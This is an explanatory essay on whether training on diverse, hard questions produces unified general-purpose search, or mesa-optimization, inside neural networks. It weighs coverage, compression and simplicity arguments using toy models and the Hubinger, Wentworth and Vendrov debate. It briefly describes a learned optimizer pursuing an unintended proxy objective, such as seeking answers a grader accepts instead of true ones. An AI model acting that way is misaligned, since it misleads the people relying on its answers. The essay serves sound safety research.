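# The argument that training on ever-harder questions selects for unified search

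## The claim and the terms it depends on

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by adjusting the parameters until it answers a large set of example questions correctly. This training specifies the right answers but not how the network should reach them. Some AI safety researchers think the network's method changes as the questions become harder and more varied. A network can answer a few easy questions with a collection of narrow rules, each covering one kind of case. As the questions multiply, the collection becomes too large to store and still misses too many cases. On this view, training then produces a single general search procedure that takes the goal set by any question and finds an answer that meets it.

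The argument has four premises:

1. Coverage: varied and hard questions outrun narrow rules. Most new questions differ from every question in training, and a rule made for one pattern is no help where the pattern is missing.
2. Compression: a search is a shorter program than the rules it replaces. Instructions for finding a way through any maze take up less room than the turn-by-turn solutions of a thousand mazes.
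3. Simplicity bias: training favours short programs. Among all the networks that would answer the training questions correctly, it tends to land on one whose method takes few bits to write down.
4. Unification: separate searches merge into one that accepts any goal.

The conclusion depends on all four. If only unification fails, the network has one compact search for chess and another for route planning, but no common machinery that anyone could redirect to a new goal.

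Coverage, compression and simplicity bias come from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They coined the word "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that runs an optimization process when someone uses it ("mesa" is Greek for "below", the counterpart of "meta"). They offered theory but no worked examples, and thought it unclear how far realistic training methods would select for such models.

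The case for unification draws most on *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth argues that a search usually works by splitting a problem into smaller problems of the same type. For example, a search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle might start by finding a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A route-finder can call itself on that smaller problem if it accepts any start and end point, but not if Seattle is built in as the destination. This is a good reason to expect a route-finder that accepts any two towns. It is a weaker reason to expect one that also accepts a chess position, and the premise needs something that general.

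The argument still circulates in much the same form. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, lecture notes for third- and fourth-year students, Hanada (2026) teaches that a model facing widely varied inputs may do better to search for a good answer by planning than to memorize one for each situation.

### Why it matters for a system that only answers questions

Hubinger and colleagues list "unintended optimization" as one of their two main safety concerns. They worry that a system could end up with a powerful optimization procedure inside it that no programmer meant to put there. This could happen even in a question-answering system whose developers want right answers from it and give it no other goal. Hubinger and colleagues call a network an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Answers are outputs,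 so a system can meet this definition without acting in the world.

Training produces that internal objective without anyone writing it, and Hanada notes that it has to match the training criterion only on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent receives the same reward whether its objective is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door. The corresponding worry about a question-answerer is that it would search for answers a grader would accept, when the developers wanted true answers.

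As a precaution, Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping each system's tasks highly restricted and building many narrow services instead of one general system. A model that takes questions on every subject is nearly the opposite of this. Wentworth sees an opportunity in unified search, because if a network contains one search with a separate place for the goal, engineers might find that place and write in a goal of their choosing. So people who fear unified search and people who hope to use it both need to know whether it forms.

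### What training selects, and how much a network can do in one go

The usual training method is gradient descent, which Hanada compares to a ball rolling on hilly ground in the dark. Each position on the ground stands for one setting of the network's parameters, and the height is the loss J, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The ball repeatedly rolls a little and stops until it reaches a low point, though not necessarily the lowest. Each step replaces every parameter θᵢ with θᵢ − ε · ∂J/∂θᵢ, where ∂J/∂θᵢ is the slope in that parameter's direction and ε is a small step size.

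In its basic form, the loss depends only on the network's outputs, not on whether the network reasoned, searched or guessed to produce them. When researchers write that gradient descent "selects for" search, they mean that a path of decreasing loss leads from the initial parameters to parameters that implement a search, and that training reaches those parameters before it settles on others.

Training can easily settle somewhere else. Hanada describes a classifier for pictures of cats and dogs whose training set includes several photographs of huskies in the snow. The rule "snow means dog" classifies those photographs correctly and lowers the loss. This rule is a heuristic, meaning a narrow learned rule that maps a recognised pattern in the input to part of an answer without comparing alternatives. This one is bad, but many heuristics are good. A bag of heuristics is a large number of them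 whose separate contributions add up to the answer, with no single procedure behind them. It is the main rival to search as an explanation of what happens inside a trained network.

The argument also involves how much a network can compute before it answers. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and a forward pass is one run of the network from the input to the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the input through a fixed stack of layers. Within a pass, each layer reads only from the layer below, so *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes information as traveling at most L steps in a model with L layers. The number of layers is the same for trivial and very hard questions. If the model writes nothing down before answering, all its computation has to fit into one pass. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning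 with Transformers* (2026) ties this limit to poor performance on problems with many steps.

Written reasoning loosens the limit, because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass and carries intermediate results forward. Hanada tested this on ChatGPT in February 2025 by asking for the price of an orange. In the problem, five apples cost $15, and someone who buys six apples and two oranges pays $50 and gets $20 back. The model replied $5 when told to give only the answer, but it worked through the steps and reached the correct $6 when asked to explain its reasoning.

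A search could therefore happen inside a single forward pass, where the number of layers limits its length, or across many passes, through the text the model writes. Evidence about one kind of search is weak evidence about the other, but the 2019 argument, which came before models that reason at length in writing, doesn't distinguish between them.

### Two meanings of "search"

People on the two sides of this debate have often meant different things by "search". Vendrov argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (August 2022) that search uses computation and memory that a network could have devoted to a better set of rules. Wentworth's essay was partly a reply, and the exchange below Vendrov's post showed that the two were using the word differently.

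Vendrov defines a search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one. The more candidates it considers, the more search-like it is. Vendrov took this definition from Demski's *Selection vs Control*, which separates two kinds of optimization. A selection process can try out options, get feedback on each and pick the best. A control process gets only one attempt, as when a heat-seeking missile flies a single path and has to steer well along it.

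Wentworth defines a general-purpose search as something that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves it. The definition doesn't specify how the search finds the plan. An outsider checks whether the search worked by looking at consequences, but the search itself need not work that way. Listing options and scoring them is one possible method, though a very inefficient one.

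Five cases show where these definitions part. Neither writer ruled on every one of them, but the definitions settle most of the rest.

| Case | How it gets its result | Vendrov: are candidates compared? | Wentworth: broad class of problems in, plan out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Compares the temperature with a set point and switches the heating | No | No, it handles one narrow problem |
| Lookup table | Retrieves a stored answer | No | No, if it covers few problems |
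| Gauss-Jordan elimination | Combines linear equations step by step until the solution can be read off | No | Yes, if linear equations are a broad enough class |
| A\* | Extends partial routes, most promising first | Yes | Yes |
| A person planning a shopping trip | Narrows things down by constraints | Hardly | Yes |

There is no disagreement about whether a thermostat or A\* (a standard path-finding algorithm) counts as search. Vendrov uses A\* as a central example of search and the thermostat as the central example of something that isn't search.

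Wentworth and Vendrov disagree mainly over how to describe planning a shopping trip. In Wentworth's example, the planner has a tight calendar and a dozen shops nearby, so they first find a free slot and then pick a shop near wherever they will be at that time. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favors the end of the day. Each consideration rules out a great many possible plans at once, and the planner never draws up ten complete trips and ranks them. Wentworth thinks this is what capable search looks like. Vendrov replied that human problem solvers evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly and rely on abstraction and analogy for the rest, and called that "not very search-like".

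Gauss-Jordan elimination divides them too, though less sharply. Vendrov objected that Wentworth's description would count the method as search, which seemed strange when it computes the solution directly. Wentworth didn't resist much, and answered that "search" was nearly a synonym for "optimization" in a narrow sense. Oliver Sourbut, in a comment on Wentworth's essay, proposed a way to divide up a closely related case, solving a least-squares problem by inverting a matrix. In this proposal, the inversion is a very powerful heuristic, and the search is the thinking around it, in which someone recognises the type of problem, recalls the method and judges that it will work.

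This case also exposes a gap in the argument. Gauss-Jordan elimination can solve endlessly many new sets of equations, and its instructions fit on a page, so it has the coverage and compactness that the premises require. Yet it works only for linear equations. If most kinds of question have a compact direct method like this, training could satisfy coverage, compression and simplicity bias with a collection of such methods, leaving little for unification to merge.

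Lookup tables are a problem for Wentworth's definition. Another participant in the exchange objected that it was broad enough to include them, along with every other way of solving a problem. The reply was that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems, which rules out small tables. But a gigantic table with an entry for every problem in a broad class would still qualify, because the definition depends only on inputs and outputs. Hubinger and colleagues had insisted that being an optimizer depends on internal structure, since a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without optimizing for anything. In practice, the gigantic table is excluded because of its size, so the wide sense of "search" already depends on the compression premise.

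Because "search" has two meanings here, two people can agree on exactly how a network works and still disagree about whether it searches. The same exchange included such a disagreement about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Its policy network proposes moves in a single pass, before the program explores any continuations. One participant thought this network definitely performs search, while Vendrov was unsure but expected that it doesn't.

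Search here means a process that takes in a problem or goal and finds an answer that meets it. A narrower sense also requires the process to compare candidates. The wide sense is better for the safety question, because a system that competently plans towards a goal nobody gave it is a problem whether it ranks a million candidates or reasons like the shopper. Vendrov's objection about the amount of computation search needs applies most strongly to the narrower sense, since evaluating candidates is what makes search computationally demanding.

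The claim also depends on the terms "retargetable" and "unified". A search is retargetable if you can make it work towards a different goal by changing only the goal it is given. A\* is retargetable on a road map because it can find a route to Denver instead of Seattle when only the destination changes. Unified search is one retargetable search procedure used across many kinds of question. A network with ten retargetable searches, one for each of ten subjects, does not have unified search.

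### Heuristics and search form a range

Whether a network runs on heuristics or on search has no clean answer, because a search algorithm can itself use a heuristic. A\*, for example, repeatedly extends whichever partial route has the lowest total of distance covered so far and estimated distance to go. The estimate comes from a heuristic. On a road map, this can be the straight-line distance to the destination, which ignores bends in the road but is quick to calculate.

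The amount of searching left to do depends on the quality of that heuristic. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois give typical figures for the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame to put them in order. When the solution is 24 moves long, a blind search that tries all sequences in order of length expands about 54 billion positions, counting an arrangement each time it recurs. A\* expands 39,135 with a weak heuristic and 1,641 with a better one. All three are searches, even in the narrower sense, but the better heuristic lets A\* avoid nearly all of the expansions that the blind search makes.

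Vendrov points out that an infinitely efficient search, one with a perfect heuristic, would never consider a bad action, and accepts that search is a continuum. Very simple systems can also seem to qualify as search. *Searching for Searching for Search*, an essay on detecting search inside networks, notes that even a thermostat could pass for a search over two options, "up" and "down". It adds that a forward pass has a limited number of steps, so a network can only approximate an open-ended search, and must use a series of heuristics to do so. The essay's attempt to define every kind of search produces a definition so broad that its author calls it useless.

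Demski finds search and control mixed together in ordinary programs. A chess program as a whole is a controller, because it plays one game and every move affects the result. It chooses its moves by searching, but deciding which position to examine next is another control problem, because each examination takes time.

A network's place on this range does not determine whether it is retargetable. Wentworth observes that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with planning a drive between almost any two towns. For a busy person, "find a free slot first" works for meetings, holidays and trips to the cinema. A network could therefore rely heavily on heuristics and still accept a new goal without retraining. Experimenters can sometimes swap the goal inside a network and see whether its plan changes to match, without first agreeing on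 how many candidates a network must consider to count as searching.

### Diversity and difficulty are separate pressures

"Harder and more varied" conflates two properties of a training set. Difficulty is how much work one question requires, and task diversity is how many different kinds of problem the set contains.

Diversity is variation in the kind of question. "What is the plural of *mouse*?" and "Is 14 an even number?" are different kinds of question, though each takes about one step to answer. Difficulty is the amount of work a question takes. Solving an 8-puzzle that is 24 moves from finished takes far more work than solving one that is two moves from finished, even though the kind of question is the same.

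Hubinger and colleagues often treat diversity and difficulty as the same thing. They attribute the appeal of search in Go, chess and shogi to the "diverse, branching nature" of those games, where "diverse" refers to the huge number of possible positions and "branching" to the way each move opens up further moves. Their toy model of the trade-off counts the distinct situations a system must handle and has no separate term for how hard each one is. Another of their examples has difficulty without diversity. A system trains on a single maze so long that a general maze-solving program is shorter than the list of turns. They suggest that training on that one maze might produce a solver for all mazes if the pressure towards short programs were strong enough.

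*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) lists compression, environmental diversity and task complexity as separate pressures. It treats all three as leading to the same result, which is doubtful because diversity and complexity strain a network in different ways.

More diverse questions increase how much a model has to store. A thousand kinds of easy question need something like a thousand rules, though each rule can be very simple. Search would hardly help with questions such as the plural of *mouse*, where there is nothing to search for. Harder questions increase the work needed for each question. In the University of Illinois figures, going from 12-move to 24-move puzzles multiplies the number of positions in a blind search by nearly 15,000, from about 3.6 million to 54 billion. For A\* with the better heuristic, the factor is about 22. A good search therefore helps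 far more on hard questions than on easy ones. Hard questions also need more sequential steps, and a forward pass has a limited number, so search is hardest to fit into a single pass on the questions where it is most useful.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since someone could count chess as one kind of problem or treat every position as its own kind. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that their count of situations depends on how one divides up the environment. But the distinction is clear enough to matter for unification. A training set of only ever harder 8-puzzles would reward a very good 8-puzzle solver, without rewarding it for also accepting chess positions.

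## Why more kinds of question might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues support the coverage premise with a small mathematical model. In it, a training process divides a limited amount of work between rules for particular cases and an ability to work out answers as cases arise. With more cases, each gets a smaller share of the work put into rules, but the network can still use its whole ability to work out answers on every case.

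### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues measure the work in bits, where each bit halves the set of possibilities. If a question has 1,024 possible answers and only one is right, isolating it takes ten halvings, or ten bits. They hypothesise that any given standard of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can supply them at runtime, while it works on the question.

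The formula uses these quantities:

- N is the number of instances, or distinct situations, that the network has to handle. Each requires "a completely distinct policy" (a policy is a way of choosing what to do), so tuning for one instance is no help with any other.
- P is the total number of bits that training supplies. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the number of bits that the network supplies at runtime on each instance.
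- f(x) is the number of bits that training must spend to produce a network capable of x.

Training spends f(x) on the search and has P − f(x) left for rules. It divides the remainder among N instances, so each gets (P − f(x))/N. The search then adds x to every instance. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training picks the x with the largest total, which they call x*:

x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x]

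"Argmax" means the value of x that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible. The only constraint is that f(x) can't exceed P.

Multiplying the expression by N gives P − f(x) + Nx and leaves its peak in the same place. Since P doesn't depend on x, the best value, x*, maximises Nx − f(x). One more bit of search adds N bits to Nx, one for each instance, and raises f(x) by f′(x), the slope of f at that point. Adding search therefore increases the total until f′(x) = N, which happens at x*. If each further bit raises f(x) by more than the last, x* grows with N.

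The argument also appeared in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a blog post by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. A reader questioned the post's statement that x comes to "dominate" the other term. The reply was that the rules' share tends to zero as N tends to infinity, leaving only x. This holds for any fixed amount of search, however small. By the slope argument, the best amount of search also increases as N grows.

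Hubinger and colleagues don't specify f or give any numbers. Suppose P is 1,000,000 and f(x) = 100x², so that a search twice as powerful uses four times as much of the budget. The slope is then 200x, and x* = N/200. The budget runs out at x = 100, because 100 × 100² is 1,000,000.

| Instances (N) | Best search (x*) | Training cost of the search | Rules' share per instance | Total with search | Total with rules alone |
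|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 100 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With 200 instances, search improves the total by 0.01 per cent. With 20,000, it doubles the total, and training puts nothing into rules. A different f would change these figures, but search would still help more as the number of instances grew.

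Search takes over in the bottom row partly because everything else now supplies far fewer bits per instance. The total per instance has dropped from about 5,000 bits to 100. If P alone doubled, some rules would return. The best search would still use 1,000,000 bits, and the other 1,000,000 would give each instance 50 bits of rules. But if N doubled along with P, the whole budget would go to search again, because all instances share one search while each needs its own rules. Rules alone would still supply 50 bits per instance, while the largest search that fits the budget would rise from 100 bits to about 141.

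Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an example from biology. Evolution has to spread its optimization over a huge range of situations, so the policies it tunes directly, such as those of plants, stay very simple. Animals with nervous systems do some of the optimizing themselves and can act well in situations that are new to them. But plants do fine in the same varied world without search, presumably because they need so little from each situation.

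### Harder questions need more bits

The formula has no term for difficulty, so R will stand for the number of bits a question needs. In the example with 20,000 instances, rules alone supply 50 bits for each. If R is 40, a network with no search answers everything correctly. If R is 80, the network needs search. If R is 150, the network fails even with search, and the developer needs a bigger training budget. Raising R can therefore leave the network short of bits, but it doesn't change the most efficient way to supply them, which depends on N.

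In this model, making questions harder without adding new kinds does almost nothing to favour search. If N stays at 200 and the questions get a hundred times harder, with R going from 40 to 4,000, the training needed for rules alone rises from 8,000 bits to 800,000. The mixture of rules and search that needs the least training still contains exactly one bit of search, and it saves 100 bits in both cases.

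That result is surprising, given how much a good search helps with hard puzzles. I wouldn't rely on it too heavily, because in the formula the four-thousandth bit of rule-making takes no more resources than the first.

Difficulty can also raise N indirectly. Only a handful of 8-puzzle positions are two moves from the solution, while many thousands are 24 moves from it, so a set of harder puzzles also contains more positions. This increases N only if those positions need different policies.

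### Questions that share a policy

Suppose that 20,000 questions fall into 200 families, and that one policy answers every question in a family. Then N is 200, the best amount of search is one bit, and there is almost no case for search. The questions themselves are the same, so the argument depends on which questions count as distinct.

A commenter on the post by Hubinger and colleagues made this objection using GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single policy, predicting the next word. The commenter thought that having more tasks made general training in advance more worthwhile, which is the opposite of what the formula implies. The commenter wasn't sure about this, and "predict the next word" describes GPT-2's objective better than its method. Still, the tasks clearly had a good deal in common, and the formula doesn't account for any overlap between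 tasks.

Rules can also cover new cases by combining. If questions differ in ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible combinations. When each feature contributes its own amount to the answer and the contributions add up, ten rules cover all of them, so a bag of heuristics can reach well beyond its training examples. But if the features interact so heavily that every combination needs its own answer, the network needs 1,024 rules. Tic-tac-toe is an easy case. It has thousands of positions, yet Hubinger and colleagues accept that simple rules play it perfectly and that training has no need to produce a search.

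A commenter proposed a game in which the player starts with a random string and adds either A or B on each of ten turns. After every turn, SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, converts the whole string into a new one. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, begins with a 1. Scrambling leaves no usable pattern, so rules of thumb should win about half the time. A player who can compute the function and tries both letters on the last turn wins three times in four. One who tries all eight sequences for the last three turns wins 255 times in 256.

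The commenter was answering someone who had claimed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. That person replied that the claim was about "realistic" tasks, and admitted not yet knowing how to define them. The real disagreement seems to be about where most questions fall between tic-tac-toe and the scrambling game, since both sides can agree about those two cases.

Chess falls in between. Hubinger and colleagues thought a network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play it well. The same sceptic expected that a large enough network, with enough training, could play well using a very large bundle of heuristics, and thought AlphaZero would remain very good without its built-in search. One of the post's authors agreed about AlphaZero and estimated that it would play at the level of an International Master, one title below grandmaster. But the author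 also suspected that the network was already doing some search internally. Strong play without built-in search is therefore evidence for combining rules only if someone looks inside the network and finds rules.

### The price of a general search

The formula also assumes that f(x) hardly depends on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by describing optimization as a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. A commenter called an earlier wording of this "blatantly false" for anything except AIXI, an idealised agent that would need unlimited computing power. Practical search relies on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general but easy if the connections all run one way and never form a loop. A search can exploit this fact only if training does the extra work of building it in.

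One author conceded that the difficulty of building an optimizer would vary between environments, but thought that environments differ much more in how much optimization they need. The commenter had the opposite intuition, "quite strongly", and the discussion ended there.

The result changes if the resources search requires grow in direct proportion to N, so that f(x) is ½Nx². At N = 200 this is the same as before. But dividing ½Nx² by N cancels the N, so the best amount of search is one bit however many instances there are. At 20,000 instances the total is 50.5 bits, compared with 50 for rules alone.

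A milder version bears directly on unification. Suppose the 20,000 instances are split equally among ten subjects, and each subject needs its own search, with the same f(x) as before. The best plan is then ten searches of 10 bits each, which together use 100,000 bits and give a total of 55 per instance. A single search that served all ten subjects would give 100, so the gain from finding one is large if it is available. But the formula assumes that it is available, because it counts f(x) only once for all N instances. The toy model therefore can't serve as evidence for unification, the premise that most needs evidence.

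Hubinger and colleagues also observe that a significant part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance. If any search in the original example needs an extra 250,000 bits, search is not worth using until N reaches 10,000. Past that point, the best x jumps from 0 to 50. In that case, a developer could add new kinds of question for a long time and see no search, then see a lot of it. This is one reason to be interested in experiments that find thresholds in task diversity.

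Runtime limits x as well. Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that the network has limited computing power, so x must have a maximum. If a search compares complete candidates one at a time, 10 bits takes about a thousand candidates and 20 bits takes about a million. The 100 bits in the bottom row of the table would take about 10³⁰, more than any network could compare. With a ceiling of 20 bits, the total at 20,000 instances is 68, which is still better than 50 but a much smaller gain.

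A search that rules out half of the remaining options at each step needs only 100 steps for 100 bits. Wentworth's shopper searches more like this, eliminating most plans by looking at a calendar. But the shopper has to know to look at the calendar, and the commenter expected that kind of knowledge to make f depend on the environment. Below its ceiling, the formula also includes no penalty for runtime. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* disputes this, because computation used for search is no longer available for better rules.

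### Problems unlike any in training

Thane Ruthenis's argument for coverage doesn't depend on counting instances. In a comment on the 2022 essay that Wentworth posted as johnswentworth, Ruthenis points out that agents in the real world often face problems for which they could not have memorised a correct or even nearly correct response. If failure is fatal, the agents that survive will be those that can solve unfamiliar problems. Ruthenis calls this "a direct pressure" towards generality, and Wentworth agreed that the essay had missed an important point.

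In the toy model, adding instances to training only reduces the share of tuning that each one's rules receive. An instance that never appears in training gets no tuning, however large P is, so the network has only x to rely on. Where it applies, novelty is therefore a stronger argument for search than variety is.

Ruthenis thinks the argument already applies to machine learning to some extent, because developers avoid repeating training examples. Storing answers to earlier questions doesn't help if every question is new, but a new question can still be a familiar kind of problem. A network that has never seen 4,718 + 2,953 can get the right answer with the ordinary rules for adding digits. The argument depends mainly on Ruthenis's condition that the network lacks even a nearly correct response, and avoiding repeats isn't enough to meet that condition.

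A problem can also be too novel for training to help, since no training could prepare a network for a problem that had nothing in common with earlier ones. If a new problem shares its surface pattern with old ones, a heuristic will do, and if the same method solves it, the network can reuse that method. Novelty favours search over both when the new problem has little in common with old ones except that it has a goal, some options and a way to tell where each option leads.

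In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave search's ability to generalize as a reason to expect trained models to learn it. A commenter on the 2019 post had already objected that search generalizes well only if the system can accurately determine its options, their consequences and how good those consequences are. AlphaZero's built-in search is given the rules of chess, so it can compute exactly where a move leads, even in a position that nobody has ever reached. A network that learns everything from examples has to learn the consequences too, and its knowledge of them may fail in the same unfamiliar situations as its heuristics.

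Ruthenis also describes a "supercharged" pressure from selecting agents that can thrive in whole environments they have never encountered, and suspects that human intelligence arose this way. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, an AI safety researcher, similarly thought that developers might reach artificial general intelligence by training on a huge variety of tasks, mimicking how evolution produced humans who learn. If this happened within two decades and with essentially current techniques, Shah put the chance that the result would be a mesa-optimizer at about 70%.

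Shah argued that gradient descent is simple and inefficient, so any sophisticated learning would have to happen inside the network it trains. Shah and Wentworth share the idea that a network learns a general ability once in training and then uses it everywhere. But in Shah's argument that ability is learning, which need not involve planning or comparing candidates, so Shah could be right even if the network does no search of the kind Wentworth describes.

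### What N would be for a question-answering model

Hubinger and colleagues don't estimate N for any real system. For a model that answers questions, N depends heavily on how one counts. Counting every differently worded question as an instance makes N larger than the number of questions anyone will ever ask, while the GPT-2 commenter's way of counting policies gives an N of 1. Counting school subjects, types of exam question, or methods of solution would give something in between, from dozens to many thousands.

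Hubinger and colleagues suggest getting round this by holding N constant at every level of detail but one and asking what happens as that level becomes more diverse. This method can show the direction of the pressure but not its strength. In the worked example, a hundredfold change in N is enough to move the result from practically no search to nothing but search, and the uncertainty about N for a language model is far wider than that.

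Measuring how much practice on one kind of question helps with another would not show why it helps. If training on geometry improves a model's answers about railway timetables, the two subjects don't need completely distinct policies. But the improvement could come from rules that both subjects share, which would lower N and weaken the case for search, or from a search that both subjects use, which is what the argument predicts. An experimenter would have to look inside the model to tell which explanation is right.

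N should include only questions whose answers a model could work out from what it already knows. The formula assigns x to every instance, but runtime work helps little with questions of pure recall, such as the plural of *mouse*.

Question types also come up at very different rates. The formula gives every instance an equal share of the tuning, whereas ordinary training gives more to the questions that appear more often. Training can produce a very good set of rules specific to a question type that appears a million times in the data, but not to one that appears only twice. If there are no similar types either, there are few good alternatives to search. So even if the coverage argument is right, a network could answer most of what people ask with heuristics and use search only for the rare questions.

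## Why a search might be shorter than many rules, and what it costs to run

The toy model measures the work that training does, while the compression premise is about description length, the number of bits needed to write a program down. A search can be a much shorter program than the rules it replaces, but it usually takes longer to run, and a network can do only a limited amount of computation for each answer.

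Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the premise with the single long maze described earlier. The program receives the maze as input and has to output a path from start to finish. If training only ever uses one maze, the program can ignore the input and output a stored list of turns. If each junction offers two ways on, each turn takes one bit, so a route with 1,000 junctions takes 1,000 bits. A general maze-solver, which marks where it has been and backs out of dead ends, might take 500 characters of code, or 4,000 bits. The solver's length stays the same however large the maze gets, so although the list is shorter for this maze, the solver is shorter for any route with more than 4,000 junctions.

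The solver is this short only because it receives the maze as input. A question about the best road from Lyon to Turin doesn't include a map. A network that has to answer only that question can store just that route. Storing a map and a route-finder saves space only if the network has to answer for many pairs of towns, and 100 towns make 4,950 pairs.

Compression also requires a pattern in the task. Hubinger and colleagues expect no benefit for a classifier trained on random noise, and the largest benefit in games such as Go and chess, where positions vary widely but one strategy, a tree search guided by heuristics, works for all of them.

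### Where search becomes the shorter program

Some made-up figures show how the comparison depends on the number of rules. Suppose a network needs a separate rule of 200 bits for each kind of question. A search takes 50,000 bits, plus 20 bits per kind of question to specify the goal. For n kinds of question, the two programs are equally long when

200n = 50,000 + 20n

This gives n = 50,000/180, or about 277.8, so search is the shorter program from 278 kinds of question upwards.

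But rules often share parts. The rules for adding three-digit and four-digit numbers both need a way to carry, which a network can store once. Suppose the shared parts take 10,000 bits and each rule then needs only 50 bits of its own. The search then becomes shorter than the rules at 1,334 kinds of question (40,000/30, rounded up).

| Kinds of question | Separate rules (bits) | Rules with shared parts (bits) | Search (bits) |
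|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 52,000 |
| 278 | 55,600 | 23,900 | 55,560 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 |
| 1,334 | 266,800 | 76,700 | 76,680 |
| 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 510,000 | 250,000 |

If sharing brings each rule down to 20 bits, the search never becomes shorter than the set of rules, because a new rule then takes no more space than a new goal. Rules that combine can take even less space.

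The search may also need more than 20 bits for each new kind of question. If it needs another 150 bits of subject knowledge for each kind to run efficiently, it becomes shorter than separate rules at about 1,667 kinds of question instead of 278. So the compression premise is safe only where the rules share little with each other and a new goal takes few bits to specify. Even there, it matters only if training favours short programs, which is a separate premise.

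### Short programs can be slow

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov accepts that the shortest program for a problem is usually some form of search, but objects that description length leaves out running time. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty.

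Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time is worth more than the computer's. With gradient descent, by contrast, the developer fixes the number of layers and the operations in each one before training starts, and training adjusts the parameters to give the best answers within that budget. Vendrov suggests a rough picture of 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Current language models have much larger budgets.

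Suppose a question requires a plan of ten steps with three choices at each step. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences. Vendrov's budget is 5 billion multiply-adds in total, so a network that evaluated every sequence separately would have about 85,000 multiply-adds and less than two bytes of memory for each. A network that went straight to an answer could use all 5 billion on that answer. With twenty steps, there are about 3.5 billion sequences, which leaves between one and two multiply-adds for each.

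This is what Vendrov means by "Search isn't free". Hubinger and colleagues made a similar point in the 2019 paper. They expected a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them, because a time penalty rewards working out heuristics in advance. They also conjectured that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

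A fixed budget differs slightly from a time penalty, though, because all the layers run whether or not they are useful. If a direct policy can't improve by using more than 30 layers, a search can use the other 20 without making the policy worse. Vendrov's objection therefore holds only if the extra computation could produce a better direct policy.

Vendrov allows that searching may carry little or no penalty in some cases, such as randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities to exploit. A preference for simple programs could then favour search. Vendrov also limits the argument to search in the narrower sense, so a network could still represent a goal and steer towards it.

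Evolution is the usual example of an optimizer that produced searchers, but Vendrov thinks it is a poor guide to gradient descent. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a small genome, which strongly favors short descriptions, whereas gradient descent sets every parameter directly. Hubinger and colleagues had noted the same difference. Vendrov adds that future training methods could create a similar bottleneck, for example if many distant computers trained one model over slow connections.

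One commenter found this hard to reconcile with human ability, and asked what an algorithm about as capable as a person would look like if it did no search. Vendrov gave the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which very likely doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. Vendrov also credited human success more to language and imitation than to individual problem-solving. The commenter replied that culture can matter a great deal without making search unimportant, which seems right. AlphaStar is a better answer than the point about culture, but it shows only that a program can play one hard game well without search.

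### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth doesn't expect training to produce a search that lists and scores whole plans either. The four-part reply to Vendrov is that a search can be efficient while remaining general and compact.

A program can generate its own heuristics by relaxing a problem. It ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution to decide where to look in the full problem. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls, which makes the shortest route a straight line. It then uses the length of that line to choose which corridors to try first.

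Relaxation also produces both of the 8-puzzle heuristics mentioned earlier. The rules allow a tile to move only to a neighbouring square, and only if that square is empty. Without the second condition, tiles can slide over one another, and each tile needs as many moves as its distance from its place in rows plus columns. The total over all tiles is the better heuristic. Without either condition, each misplaced tile needs only one move, so the total is the number of tiles out of place, which is the weaker heuristic. A network that stored the short procedure of dropping rules wouldn't need to store a separate heuristic for every problem.

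However, relaxation saves bits partly by doing more work at runtime, which Vendrov says is the scarce resource. Counting rows and columns is quick, but working out which rule to drop may be slow unless training has already done it and stored the result.

Stored heuristics don't have to be numerous either, because they depend more on the environment than on the goal. Wentworth's explanation is that problems in the same environment share constraints. The laws of physics, a person's budget and the hours in a day stay the same whether the goal is a holiday or a haircut, and the same few constraints tend to be the tightest. If 500 bits of heuristics serve 1,000 goals, they add half a bit per goal. But a new environment needs new heuristics, and Wentworth notes that straight-line distance is little help in moderating an online debate. This part of the reply therefore supports one search per environment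 better than one search for everything.

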